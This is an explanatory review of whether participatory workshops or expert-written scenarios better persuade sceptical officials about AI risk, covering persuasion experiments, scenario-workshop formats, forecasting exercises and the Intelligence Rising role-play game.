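# Do Participatory or Expert-Written Scenarios Persuade Decision Makers about AI Risk?

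## What is being compared, and what counts as persuading a decision maker

A scenario describes a possible course of future events to help people think about decisions, and it need not be a forecast. Armed forces, oil companies and public health agencies have long used scenarios. In recent years, researchers worried about artificial intelligence have written and staged them for officials and AI developers, many of whom doubt that AI poses serious risks. An *expert-written scenario* is one that specialists write and an audience reads. A *participatory scenario* takes some or all of its content from the people it is meant to inform.

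Suppose a deputy director in a technology ministry has one free afternoon. She is a sceptic, meaning she currently rates serious AI risk as low or not worth acting on. She can read a forty-page account by specialists of how AI development might go wrong over the next five years, or she can join eleven colleagues in building such an account with the help of a *facilitator*, who runs the session. The question is which is more likely to change what she believes and then what she does in her job.

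### Reading, playing and writing

There is a middle case between reading a scenario and writing one, so it helps to distinguish three grades of participation.

At the lowest grade, the official reads a finished text. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, produced one such set of scenarios for policymakers, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff listed 25 factors that might shape the path of AI and cut them to nine. They treated each as a yes-or-no question (for example, whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold), which gives 512 possible combinations. They discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, and sorted the rest into roughly ten types. Outside experts commented during the process, but policymakers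 became involved only after the text was finished.

In a *role-play exercise*, also called a tabletop exercise or war game, experts supply the opening situation and participants, playing governments or companies, decide how to respond. Often a facilitator decides what each action leads to. Experts and participants therefore share authorship of the scenario, but the experts usually supply the premise that AI has become dangerous, which is what a sceptic doubts.

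At the highest grade, the participants write the scenario, choosing the driving forces, events and consequences. They can also write a future in which the risks do not materialise, so an organiser who wants to raise concern gives up most control over the message.

Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher who surveyed ways of thinking about AI's future, favored participatory methods. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) called workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools available, provided they are realistic, integrative and data-driven. Avin was arguing for a method, not reporting a test result, and the chapter led directly to a role-play game about AI.

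### Persuading the people in the room, and everyone else

Whether taking part in a workshop persuades the participants is a separate question from whether the finished product persuades people who were not there, though enthusiasts for workshops tend to conflate the two. A minister who reads the report of a workshop her staff attended does not get whatever effect the arguing and deciding had on them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a scenario from a NATO workshop as one of the expert texts it compared with co-writing, because to an outside reader a workshop's product is simply something that experts wrote.

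A scenario may affect the people who help write it differently from those who only read it. Twelve officials may come out of a workshop convinced but produce a compromise document that convinces nobody else. A vivid text by a single author may be read in several ministries by people who had not taken part in a workshop.

### From attention to lasting change

"Persuaded" can mean anything from having understood the story to having rewritten a regulation. The steps below run roughly from easiest to hardest, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

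| Step | What it means for the official | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | She reads to the end, or stays and follows the session | Attendance, reading records, survey items on absorption |
| Belief | She thinks serious harm from AI likelier or nearer than she did | Her probability estimates, set against those of a comparison group |
| Policy preference | She favours a particular measure, such as compulsory testing of new models | Her support for that measure with its costs stated |
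| Decision | She drafts, funds, signs or votes differently | Memos, budgets, votes |
| Lasting change | The difference survives new arguments and a new minister | The same measures months later; rules and posts still in place |

The experimental evidence for the link between attention and belief is decent. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed a 15-item questionnaire to measure "transportation", their word for absorption in a story. Readers report, for instance, whether they could picture the events and whether their minds wandered. Those who scored higher held beliefs closer to those the story implied. That could mean that readers inclined to agree get more absorbed, so Green and Brock varied the reading instructions in an experiment with 258 people. Instructions that reduced absorption also reduced agreement with the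 story.

The links from belief to policy attitudes and behaviour are weaker. Ashkinaze and colleagues raised *psychological closeness* (how near and relevant to one's own life a risk feels) by almost the same amount on two topics, but moved policy attitudes substantially on only one. The psychologist Leon Festinger complained in an address on opinion change that his field had a large literature on changing opinions but very little on whether people then acted differently.

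Later role-play research did not close the gap. Kidron (1977), in *The Effectiveness of Experiential Methods in Training and Education*, reviewed it and described an experiment by Irving Janis and Leon Mann in which women played a lung cancer patient receiving bad news from a doctor, while a control group listened to a recording of such a session. The players' attitudes to smoking changed significantly more than the control group's. Their reported smoking also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. In a related study, players' attitudes shifted further when the "doctor" had high status, but there was again no significant difference in smoking. Officials' private opinions affect their decisions less directly than smokers' opinions affect their smoking, because superiors, budgets and the law also constrain officials. The best-known claims that scenarios changed large decisions,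 such as those about the oil company Shell, come from case histories, not experiments.

Older papers differ on how long the change lasts. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, cited two studies in which role-play produced more persistent persuasion than passively received messages. Kidron (1977) judged its effects on attitudes limited and relatively short-lived, citing a study of racial prejudice in which role-players scored significantly lower than a control group immediately afterwards, but not on a delayed test. Both can be right, because the effect of role-play may outlast that of a lecture and still fade.

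### Why taking part might persuade more

The classic finding on how people are persuaded by reasons they produce themselves comes from experiments that Janis and Bert King published in 1954 and 1956. Some participants had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. According to the summary in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), they moved further towards that view than people who only heard the speech, or who read out a prepared one with attention to delivery. Janis and King thought that the improvisers had persuaded themselves by rehearsing and inventing arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith found the evidence for that explanation suggestive but not conclusive.

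Greenwald listed five possible explanations, and they carry over fairly directly to a workshop. An official who has to argue a position may notice and remember the points in its favour, or may go looking for them. She may trust an argument more because it feels like her own, which is what workshop organisers usually mean by ownership. She can also tailor the case to herself, because she knows whether she cares most about hospital systems, elections or her own department's liability, and an outside expert does not. This tailoring is the most plausible way for a workshop to make the argument personally relevant.

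The remaining explanation is dissonance, the discomfort of having said something one does not believe, which a person can relieve by coming to believe it. Festinger and Carlsmith had students do deliberately dull tasks for an hour, then paid some of them to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, students who had not told this lie rated the tasks at −0.45, those paid one dollar to tell it at +1.35, and those paid twenty dollars at −0.05. The larger payment was apparently enough of an excuse for the lie. By analogy, an official ordered to attend has a better excuse for what she said in the room than a volunteer does. The analogy is shaky, though, because Kidron also describes experiments in which larger rewards were associated with more attitude change.

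A workshop also lets officials hear from people like themselves. The standard illustration is Kurt Lewin's experiments on persuading housewives to accept unfamiliar meats, in which group discussion among housewives worked better than a lecture. A sceptical official may discount a warning from a campaigner but take it seriously from the colleague who runs procurement.

Participation is not a dependable advantage. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, noted that three theories of attitude change disagree about how role-play compares with passive exposure when people care a great deal about an issue and when they care little. In an experiment by Douglas Little, improvising a speech changed attitudes more than reading one when subjects were told to counterargue, but he found no general advantage for improvising. Kidron also cites Janis's point that a role-play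 that barely engages the player is unlikely to change her attitude. If that holds for workshops, taking part might do little extra to persuade an official who thinks AI risk is a fringe concern, even though such officials are the people organisers want to reach.

### Why an expert's text might persuade more

A text by recognised specialists has an authority that a group of non-specialists cannot provide. It is less clear how long that authority helps. Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested whether opinions taken from credible and less credible sources last equally well. Earlier research had found a "sleeper effect", in which some opinion changes grew with time. One proposed reason was that listeners at first discount a communicator whose motives they suspect, but later remember the message without the suspicion. If that holds for AI, a survey on the day of reading could understate how much a text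 by a known campaigner eventually persuades its readers.

Expert-written scenarios also have the advantages of coherence and technical detail. Specialists can spend months removing contradictions, as the Centre for Future Generations did, which a dozen officials cannot do in one afternoon. Detail may matter because readers get absorbed in what seems real to them. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 undergraduates, found that readers who thought a story was more realistic tended to be more absorbed in it. This is only a correlation, and absorption may instead make a story seem more realistic, since Green and Brock found that absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes.

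AI developers are a harder audience on this account. In *Narrative Transportation*, a review of the field, Green and Appel (2024) suggest that personal experience strengthens a story's effect when it agrees with the story, but can make readers critical and break their absorption when it contradicts the story. An engineer who watches models fail every day has plenty of experience that could contradict a story about AI. Green and Appel also define a narrative by its characters, its passage of time and its chains of cause and effect. Many policy scenarios have no characters, so research on stories applies to them only in part.

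A text can also reach more people than a workshop. A workshop needs a room, a facilitator and an afternoon from every participant, while a text can be sent to every official in a government at almost no cost. A small effect on thousands of readers may matter more than a large effect on twelve players, unless those twelve make the decision. But Avin points out that expert predictions tend to fare poorly and that open disagreement among experts can paralyse an audience. Our deputy director, for example, may well have two confident reports that contradict each other.

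### What a fair comparison requires

The most common evidence from AI workshops is the *before-and-after survey*, in which participants answer the same questions before and after an event, with no comparison group. If concern rises, the cause may be the workshop, that week's news, or participants' guesses about what the organisers hoped to hear.

Random assignment deals with much of this. The organisers recruit officials who are willing to do either activity, then randomly assign each one to read or attend. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything that preceded the activities, including unmeasured traits. Any later difference between the groups then reflects either the activities or chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce. Adding a third group that spends the afternoon on something unrelated shows whether either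 activity works better than neither. Researchers appear never to have run such a trial with officials or AI developers.

Unless people are assigned to groups at random, they may select themselves into groups that differ from the start. Festinger and Carlsmith describe this problem in a study by Herbert Kelman, who offered rewards of different sizes for making a statement against one's own opinion. More people complied when the reward was larger, so the groups he compared contained different kinds of people, and the results had no unequivocal interpretation. Similarly, officials who accept an invitation to a four-hour AI exercise are probably more curious about AI than those who decline.

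Random assignment alone does not show which part of an activity caused its effect. If the workshop lasts four hours and the text takes forty minutes, any advantage of the workshop may come from the extra time. In an account of wartime experiments with films, the Social Science Research Council contrasts simply evaluating a product with "controlled variation", in which researchers change one element at a time and can draw broader conclusions. For scenarios, that would mean giving both groups equal time and the same underlying facts, and varying only the degree of participation.

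Group pressure is harder to remove. Kidron reports another reviewer's warning that role-play may make certain answers look socially desirable without changing what people think. It helps if someone with no apparent link to the session questions participants privately. Festinger and Carlsmith presented their final interview as part of an unrelated survey by the psychology department. Participants also influence one another, so a workshop of twelve officials does not provide twelve independent observations, and a serious trial needs many workshops.

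The facilitator also brings views, and in a role-play exercise can often decide that a participant's cautious policy failed. A trial with a single facilitator therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the person. Participants may also react against what they think the sponsor wants. Kidron describes a study in which 149 white and 31 black police officers attended weekly role-play sessions during their training. The white officers became more aware of racial problems but also more prejudiced. The researcher thought this was partly because they saw the programme as serving only black officers. A sceptic who suspects that a workshop is meant to convert her could react in the same way.

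### Persuasion is not accuracy

A scenario can fully persuade its audience and still leave them worse informed. Greenwald told 50 students that they would write essays defending either a general or a specialised college education, assigned the sides arbitrarily, and had the students judge a set of arguments before they wrote anything. Students who expected to defend their own view accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others, while students who expected to argue against their own view accepted roughly equal numbers from both sides. This suggests that a sceptical official might give the case for AI risk a fairer hearing when playing a worried safety adviser than when playing a sceptic.

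But the students' opinions also moved towards their assigned side before they had written anything. On a 20-point scale of support for specialised education, those assigned to defend it averaged 12.0 and those assigned to oppose it 9.4. The arbitrary assignment set the direction of the shift, so the same technique would presumably move officials towards complacency if the organisers gave them complacent roles. Stories are no safer, since Green and Brock found that readers' absorption in a story went with beliefs that matched it, and that labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to those beliefs.

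Testing for accuracy requires different questions, with answers that researchers can check, such as facts about present AI systems or forecasts that will come due within a year or two. Researchers must also count some falls in concern as successes, since a participant who arrived with an exaggerated estimate ought to leave with a lower one. They can't check an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe in time to be useful. If that estimate rises after a workshop or a reading, the rise is evidence of persuasion, but judging whether the new estimate is more accurate requires evidence about AI that a survey of the participants can't supply.

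## Workshops in which the participants write the scenario

Most organisers give officials a format that breaks the writing into steps, and in choosing it they decide part of the scenario before the workshop begins. This matters to sceptics because organisers have often already decided whether powerful AI arrives at all.

### Two uncertainties, four futures

The best-known format starts from a decision that the participants face, such as whether to require tests of new AI models. "Will AI become dangerous?" would not be a suitable starting point, because no official gets to decide that. The group lists the forces that could change the right decision and selects two that seem both important and hard to predict. Each force becomes an axis with two ends, and crossing the axes gives four combinations. The participants then write one scenario for each combination.

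Our deputy director's group might choose the speed of AI progress and the degree of cooperation between governments as its two variables. It would then have to describe four scenarios, one for each combination of fast or slow progress with cooperation or rivalry.

FoAM, an arts and research network, teaches a version in which participants ask what became of each uncertainty they listed in this world. They also work out how the world got there from the present and who the main characters are. Everyone agrees on a short outline, or "skeleton". Small groups or volunteers then turn it into a story, sometimes after the workshop, so the prose a minister reads may come from one or two people.

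Facilitators who follow *Module 6*, a guide from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, set aside a day to a day and a half. They need four breakout rooms, each with a computer and a large screen so that participants can watch the text being written. In a later activity, each of four groups checks how well common policy assumptions hold in one of the scenarios. This activity is probably the closest the format comes to a real decision. An official who has assumed that companies will report accidents voluntarily may find that the assumption fails in two of the four scenarios.

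Organisers influence the scenario most through its axes. Under Stanford's *Futures Activity Instructions*, a team chooses two of eight ready-made trend cards and puts the extreme version of each trend at one end of an axis and a milder version at the other, so every future contains both trends to some degree. If one of the two cards described dangerous AI, a sceptic could write about a future with mild danger but not one without danger.

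Two axes also leave out a lot. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which its staff wrote for policymakers, uses six uncertainties. Even with only two outcomes each, these would give 64 combinations, far more than a workshop could write up, so somebody has to choose among them. The office reports that people across government have used its earlier set widely, which is evidence that they paid attention to the scenarios but not that they changed their decisions.

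Workshops for senior officials often use scenarios written in advance. For *AI National Security Scenarios*, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day in March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The scenarios in the summary report come from a background paper, so the officials seem mostly to have discussed scenarios that others had drafted.

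### The futures wheel

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* that a futures wheel requires only paper and a pen. The facilitator writes an event in the middle of the sheet and asks what would happen if it occurred. The answers form an inner ring. The facilitator asks the same question about each answer to produce a second ring. Three rounds are usually enough. In the last round, facilitators often ask what the consequences mean for the event in the middle.

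Suppose the event is that a tax office lets an AI system draft every assessment. A participant might say that staff will check fewer assessments by hand. That could let a single error reach thousands of taxpayers, whose appeals could then overwhelm the courts. The finished sheet shows such chains of consequences.

A wheel shows what could follow from the central event but not how likely it is. Someone who gives each of three links a 70% chance should give the whole chain about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and less if she also doubts that the central event will happen. Vivid consequences in the outer ring can easily make people overlook this. The facilitator also chooses the central event, which is the scenario's premise.

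Fröhling and colleagues used the wheel to compare risks identified by AI agents with risks identified by people. They ran six copies of the language model GPT-4.1 mini at a time and gave each a one-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic". The agents considered four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that arranges assisted dying. Over 30 runs, the agents produced an average of 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot, which the researchers reduced to 27 and 47 distinct risks. Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople filled in the same kind of wheel online, each working alone. Without AI help, the experts identified 7 to 17 risks per use and the laypeople 14 to 20.

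Other experts rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They classed 93% of the agents' risks as systemic, meaning roughly that the harm could spread through society or markets. For people working without AI help, the share ranged from 12% to 100%, with the highest figure coming from experts on the assisted-dying app. The raters found the risks people identified less original than the agents', but more likely and more severe. Separate expert panels rated the two sets of risks, so differences between the raters may explain part of the gap.

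In interviews, seven senior specialists added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One asked what would happen if a child told only the toy about abuse. The specialists liked starting from a ready-made list, but stressed that drawing up risks together reveals hidden assumptions and gives people a stake in the decisions that follow. An organiser who has agents fill in the wheel may cover more risks but lose these benefits. The experiment could not test this, because its human participants never worked in groups and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

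A pilot run also showed how much the choice of participants matters. Before the researchers gave the agents different attitudes, over 90% of the last-round consequences were risks rather than benefits. An organiser who invites only worried people can expect a similar imbalance.

### Writing alone, then revising in a group

Some organisers have participants write before they talk. One AI scenario forecasting workshop, whose participants included people from the industry, had three sessions. Each participant first wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Groups of three then read, discussed and revised one another's scenarios. The last session was for open discussion and more revision, followed by brief feedback.

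To guide the discussion, the organisers asked the groups when they would expect ASI if they saw a colleague's scenario come true up to a certain stage. They asked similar questions about the probability that humanity loses power over its future and the probability that things go well.

Such conditional estimates help a group find out where it disagrees. A sceptic might put the probability of losing power at 1% today, and say it would be only 2% if the first three stages came true but 40% after the fourth, in which AI systems begin to run AI research unsupervised. Her group would then know to argue about the fourth stage. The 40% would not show that the workshop had persuaded her, because her overall estimate may not have changed. If she gives the story only a 2% chance of reaching stage four, that path adds 0.8 percentage points to her total (2% of 40%), which is consistent with her original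 1%.

The template steers participants mainly through its endpoint. All five stages lead towards ASI, so a sceptic can set its arrival a century later but cannot easily write a future without it.

Six participants let the organisers publish their scenarios, three of them anonymously. Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. The organisers thought a version with much more writing might work better. The preference for writing fits the older experiments, in which people who improvised arguments changed their views more than people who listened to them, but participants can be satisfied with a workshop without changing their minds. One organiser thought the workshop had mostly pushed people to do something they already wanted to do, which suggests that the participants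 were quite unlike reluctant officials.

A student AI safety group later tried a modified version, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours of silent writing and small-group talk. The organisers dropped the conditional estimates and thought this improved the workshop. They also asked participants to forecast results on seven AI benchmarks for 31 January 2025, though in hindsight they would have used about three. Such forecasts let participants check fairly soon whether their picture of AI progress was accurate.

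### Four ready-made scenarios and a set of forecasts

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people took part, including specialists in AI technology and policy and Metaculus's professional forecasters.

The organisers had already written four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced, whether one developer or several led the field, and how far companies and countries cooperated. The specialists named developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers worked with them to rank these developments. For the top twenty or so, they looked for relevant US government policies or agreements between AI companies and wrote forecasting questions. Mixed teams, each with at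 least one professional forecaster, then estimated the probabilities.

One question concerned policies on AI hardware. The median forecast probability that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on whether such policies were in place. A developer counted as at the frontier if its largest training run came within a factor of ten of the computing power used to train the first transformative AI system. Definitions like this make it possible to check a scenario, which is seldom possible with a story alone.

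One group also wrote a story for its scenario, in which the world agrees to a lasting pause. In the story, OpenAI releases GPT-5 in mid-2025. The next year, terrorists use a model of that level to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty banning the largest training runs. China, held back by export controls, has still not trained a model as good as GPT-4. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025, but Chinese companies had passed GPT-4 by then. The story was coherent and detailed, but its treaty depended on the mistaken assumption that China would still be behind GPT-4.

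Metaculus reported that only five or six people on average answered each question, and warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. With so few forecasters, one person's change of mind can shift the median. Metaculus also acknowledged that hardware policies might have effects other than changing the number of frontier developers.

The workshop's purpose was to find policies that would reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, so it took for granted that the risk deserved attention. The report was intended for US policymakers, who had not written any of it. A sceptical official would see it as another expert text, even though it came out of a workshop.

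### Scenarios written by citizens

People affected by AI can also write scenarios. In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) argue that regulators who govern AI by assessing its risks need better ways to anticipate how it may affect a diverse public. They propose using scenarios for this and provide a guidebook for scientists, policymakers and legislators. They favor scenarios for their inclusion and foresight, and do not claim to have shown that they persuade officials.

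In an earlier study, the same three researchers had a diverse group of respondents write scenarios about generative AI in the news. They used these scenarios to list 50 kinds of impact under ten themes, such as labour, security and social cohesion.

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used the list to get a wider range of scenarios from GPT-4. When they gave it only the theme of well-being, nine of its ten stories dealt with mental harm and none with physical harm. They got the full range only by naming each of the 50 impacts in turn. This seems to conflict with the finding by Fröhling and colleagues that AI agents cover a wider range than people. The most likely explanation is that those agents had six different attitudes and three rounds of questions to work through, while GPT-4 at first had a single theme.

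Barnett and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite each story as if the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act were in force. They showed 117 pairs of stories to 234 people, who generally thought the rules would reduce harms to labour and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security. The readers were members of the public judging a policy inside a story, and the researchers did not track whether the readers' support for the policy changed.

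*Scenarios in Computing Research*, by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, reviews 59 computing studies published between January 2015 and January 2025. Each used scenarios to explore an emerging technology, most often AI. In three, the researchers wrote and evaluated the scenarios alone. The other 56 involved participants to very different degrees.

| Level | What participants could do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
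| Consult | Rate or comment on scenarios or options | 21 |
| Include | Change options that the researchers had drafted | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the process and control its outcome | 5 |

At the "consult" level, experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 studies, so the most common kind of participation was largely reacting to someone else's text. Only 20 of the 59 studies used workshops to produce scenarios. In 19 studies, the researchers wrote the scenarios after observing the people concerned, so a study can be called participatory even if its participants wrote none of the scenario.

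The reviewers did not record whether any of the 59 studies measured an effect on decisions, but they did record each study's main purpose. Twenty-two studies aimed to learn what people need or value, and 12 aimed to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures. Ten aimed to provoke ethical reflection, which is the purpose closest to persuasion.

### Ownership without writing

Workshop organisers often say that people act on a scenario only if they feel it is theirs. Persson, Amann and colleagues looked into this in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, with ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in the Swedish city of Borås. The managers spent a day in two groups working on the future of recycling. Each group read and discussed a scenario the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT, then picked one direction for each of seven themes, such as whether energy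 would be cheap or scarce.

The facilitators turned these choices into prompts for ChatGPT while the managers listened to a presentation. The published prompts contain eight statements for one scenario and nine for the other, although each group had chosen only seven directions. The managers then discussed the drafts and revised them with the facilitators. ChatGPT had presented one trend as good news, but some managers thought it was bad, and this led to a useful argument.

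Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. They tended to agree that creating a scenario had given them a sense of ownership over it, even though ChatGPT had written the first drafts and the facilitators had typed the prompts. Choosing what went into the scenario and arguing over the result may be enough to create that feeling. But the study had no comparison group that only read all four scenarios, so it cannot show how much of the feeling came from taking part.

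Persson and colleagues also considered whether ownership makes people favour their own scenario. Three of the six respondents thought the scenario they had helped create captured the future best, and the researchers took this as a sign that ownership had not biased them. The sample is too small to tell. With four scenarios, people choosing at random would pick their own a quarter of the time, and three or more out of six would do so about one time in six. The managers rated their memory of their own scenario slightly higher, at 3.8 against 3.4 for the others, but that difference could also easily be chance.

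### Putting citizens' scenarios in front of officials

A project in South Yorkshire, England, went further by showing its workshops' stories to people who had not made them. Mason, Tyszczuk and colleagues (2026), in *Climate ReAssemblies*, started from the recommendations of a regional citizens' assembly on climate change. They paid 16 residents to attend three evening workshops, and 14 came each time. Groups of four or five made up stories from cards showing a recommendation, a local object, a period from one day to 100 years, and a "disruptor" such as that day's news. The residents decided what the stories were about, and an illustrator turned one story from each group into an animation.

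In March 2025, the researchers showed these animations to officials from the four local councils and the regional authority. They held four roundtables of two and a half hours, each with four to six participants, and matched the topic to the officials' responsibilities. The officials also tried the card game, then discussed what would have to change for the story or recommendation to become real.

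Soon after the roundtable on trees, the regional authority began its own consultation with citizens on a recommendation to plant 1.4 million trees. Soon after the one on travel, it adapted the card game for a schools' climate conference. But Mason and colleagues report that they have not yet seen substantial evidence of direct influence on policy. Few senior officials came, and all the officials asked for anonymity, which the researchers thought made the discussion more guarded than the residents' had been.

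In both cases, the authority took up a way of involving the public. Mason and colleagues do not report that any official came to see climate change differently or chose a different measure because of a story. Because the officials played the card game as well as watching the animations, even the follow-up cannot show what the residents' scenarios would achieve by themselves.

In an influential paper, *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), the environmental policy scholar David Cash and colleagues argued that knowledge is more likely to affect decisions when its users find it credible, relevant ("salient" in the paper) and legitimate. Users find work credible when they think its evidence and arguments are sound, relevant when it helps with a choice they face, and legitimate when they think the process was fair and took account of people with different values and interests.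 Cash and colleagues also thought that efforts to improve one of these qualities often damage another. They based their argument on cases from environment and development policy, so for AI scenarios it is a plausible hypothesis that still needs testing.

The South Yorkshire residents had a fairly good claim to legitimacy, though the researchers regretted that no women from minority groups had taken part. Matching each roundtable to the officials' responsibilities helped make it relevant to them. Credibility was harder to establish, since an official can enjoy an animation about growing food locally and still want figures on yield and cost. Professional forecasters gave the Metaculus report some technical credibility, but a sceptic could object that one of its organisers had publicly campaigned for a pause.

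If our deputy director's workshop produced a report, her minister would probably find it relevant because officials who know the ministry's work had written it. He might still question how much twelve civil servants know about AI. Bringing in specialists would make the report more credible, but if they rewrote the scenario, her colleagues could reasonably stop regarding it as their own. An AI company that had not taken part could dismiss either version as the government's view of its business.

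## Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to advanced AI

Most of the workshops described so far let participants write at least part of the story. In Intelligence Rising, participants role-play using technologies and rules that specialists designed in advance. One of its designers' aims was to make AI's dangers and the radical change it could bring feel plausible to people in government and industry, so the game is a more direct attempt than those workshops to persuade someone like our deputy director.

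### From free play to fixed rules

The game grew out of a 2017 session at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Avin and two researchers acted out a future with advanced AI. The scenario did not end well, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge research centre where Avin works.

Over the next two years, he and his colleagues ran more than 30 sessions with three to 70 people each. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) explain in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that players in these early sessions could try any action they liked, and often chose their own roles. The facilitator decided what each action led to, sometimes using a random number generator. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in that game, unemployment was 17.1%,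 China was about to settle 10,000 people on Mars, and someone had reportedly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

Scenarios this varied are hard to compare. At a five-day workshop in 2019, the team wrote fixed roles and rules, which made the sessions more similar and easier to run. An online version followed in 2020.

The designers' account of the game's purpose has changed a little. In 2020, they wanted to explore possible futures and to train AI developers and policy professionals to think about the problems ahead. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) kept the first purpose but described the second as raising awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, says in its *Trustees'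 Report* (2024) that it hopes decision makers will make good decisions based on the latest research and an awareness of the risks.

The two purposes can conflict, because a game for exploring the future should allow outcomes in which AI causes little trouble, while raising awareness of catastrophe works best if catastrophe is a likely outcome.

### One turn of the game

A standard game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for military ("hard") power, soft power, cyber power and budget. It also has a supply of AI researchers, called "talent". A turn takes about half an hour and stands for two years.

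The introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, set out the basic rules. The teams first negotiate, then each commits to two actions without knowing what the others have chosen. One of the two actions may be secret. An action can be almost anything a government or company might do, such as passing a law, hiring researchers or blockading a port.

Each team also assigns all its talent to research. A chart called the technology tree shows which discoveries depend on earlier ones. A team that develops a general language model, for example, gains a point of talent. It can then build a product that continues a user's text, worth a point of budget, or a system for automated propaganda, worth a point of soft power. The tree has four levels, and the last contains two forms of "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam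 engine did. One is AGI, and the other is a collection of specialised AI services that together could do similar work.

The facilitator then rules on the actions, usually by rolling six-sided dice, on which a five or six is a success. In the 2020 version, each unit of talent assigned to a research project added one die to the roll. If one success is enough, one unit gives a 33% chance and three units give about 70%. The facilitator tells the teams what happened and adjusts their scores and a global stability score, which starts at seven out of ten.

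A team wins if one of its powers stays three points ahead of everyone else's for a full turn, or if it safely develops transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops transformative AI without enough safety work.

These rules leave a lot to the facilitator. They do not settle whether a government can nationalise a company or exactly how safe an advanced system is, and facilitators differed in how they handled both questions.

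### A treaty that collapsed

Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated one online game that shows how the rules work together. It had five players, at least some of them from an AI safety training programme.

The US team spent six years of game time negotiating a treaty under which Washington would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, Beijing would do the same with Tencent, and all safety research would be public. The teams then realised that companies nobody was playing, such as OpenAI, would keep making AI more capable anyway. Meanwhile, the player for China had been using secret actions since the first turn to build up cyber power, and was close to winning with it.

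To prevent this, the US team told Alphabet that it would ignore some research on cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. Alphabet attempted AGI with its one remaining unit of talent and failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China's cyber power decided the game. After China had spent years checking its own AI system for safety, Gruetzemacher rolled a ten-sided die to determine whether the system was safe, and it was. China used it to establish communist rule over the world.

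Confusion about the rules contributed a lot to the collapse. The Alphabet player had wanted to do the research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked. The US team had already used both its actions and did not think to ask for an exception in the two minutes it had. Gruetzemacher wrote afterwards that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could keep such work secret, but the move had caught him off guard. The China player, who had played before, had asked for that role because he expected the others to be kind and cooperative, and he wanted to teach them a lesson about ruthless opponents.

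One of the US players wrote that the game gave him, for the first time, a visceral sense of how a few minutes of mistakes might end in catastrophe. The designers hope for this kind of effect. But people who join an AI safety training programme are rarely sceptics, so his reaction is weak evidence of how a sceptic would respond.

### Who played the 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The table shows who played, with paid games counted from the list in the article by Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

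| Group | Games | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| University courses | 7 | 7 |
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 7 | 4 |
| Training outside universities | 6 | 4 |
| Student groups | 6 | 3 |
| Conferences | 5 | 1 |
| AI companies | 4 | 2 |
| Academic groups | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance companies | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |

Of the 38 games held outside conferences, 21 were paid and 17 were unpaid. The text of the article gives 22 paid games, but the list shows that one of those took place at a conference.

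Outside conferences, a game usually had eight to 12 players, in teams of two or three. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, through circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. All five conferences were effective altruism conferences, part of a movement in which many people work on AI risk.

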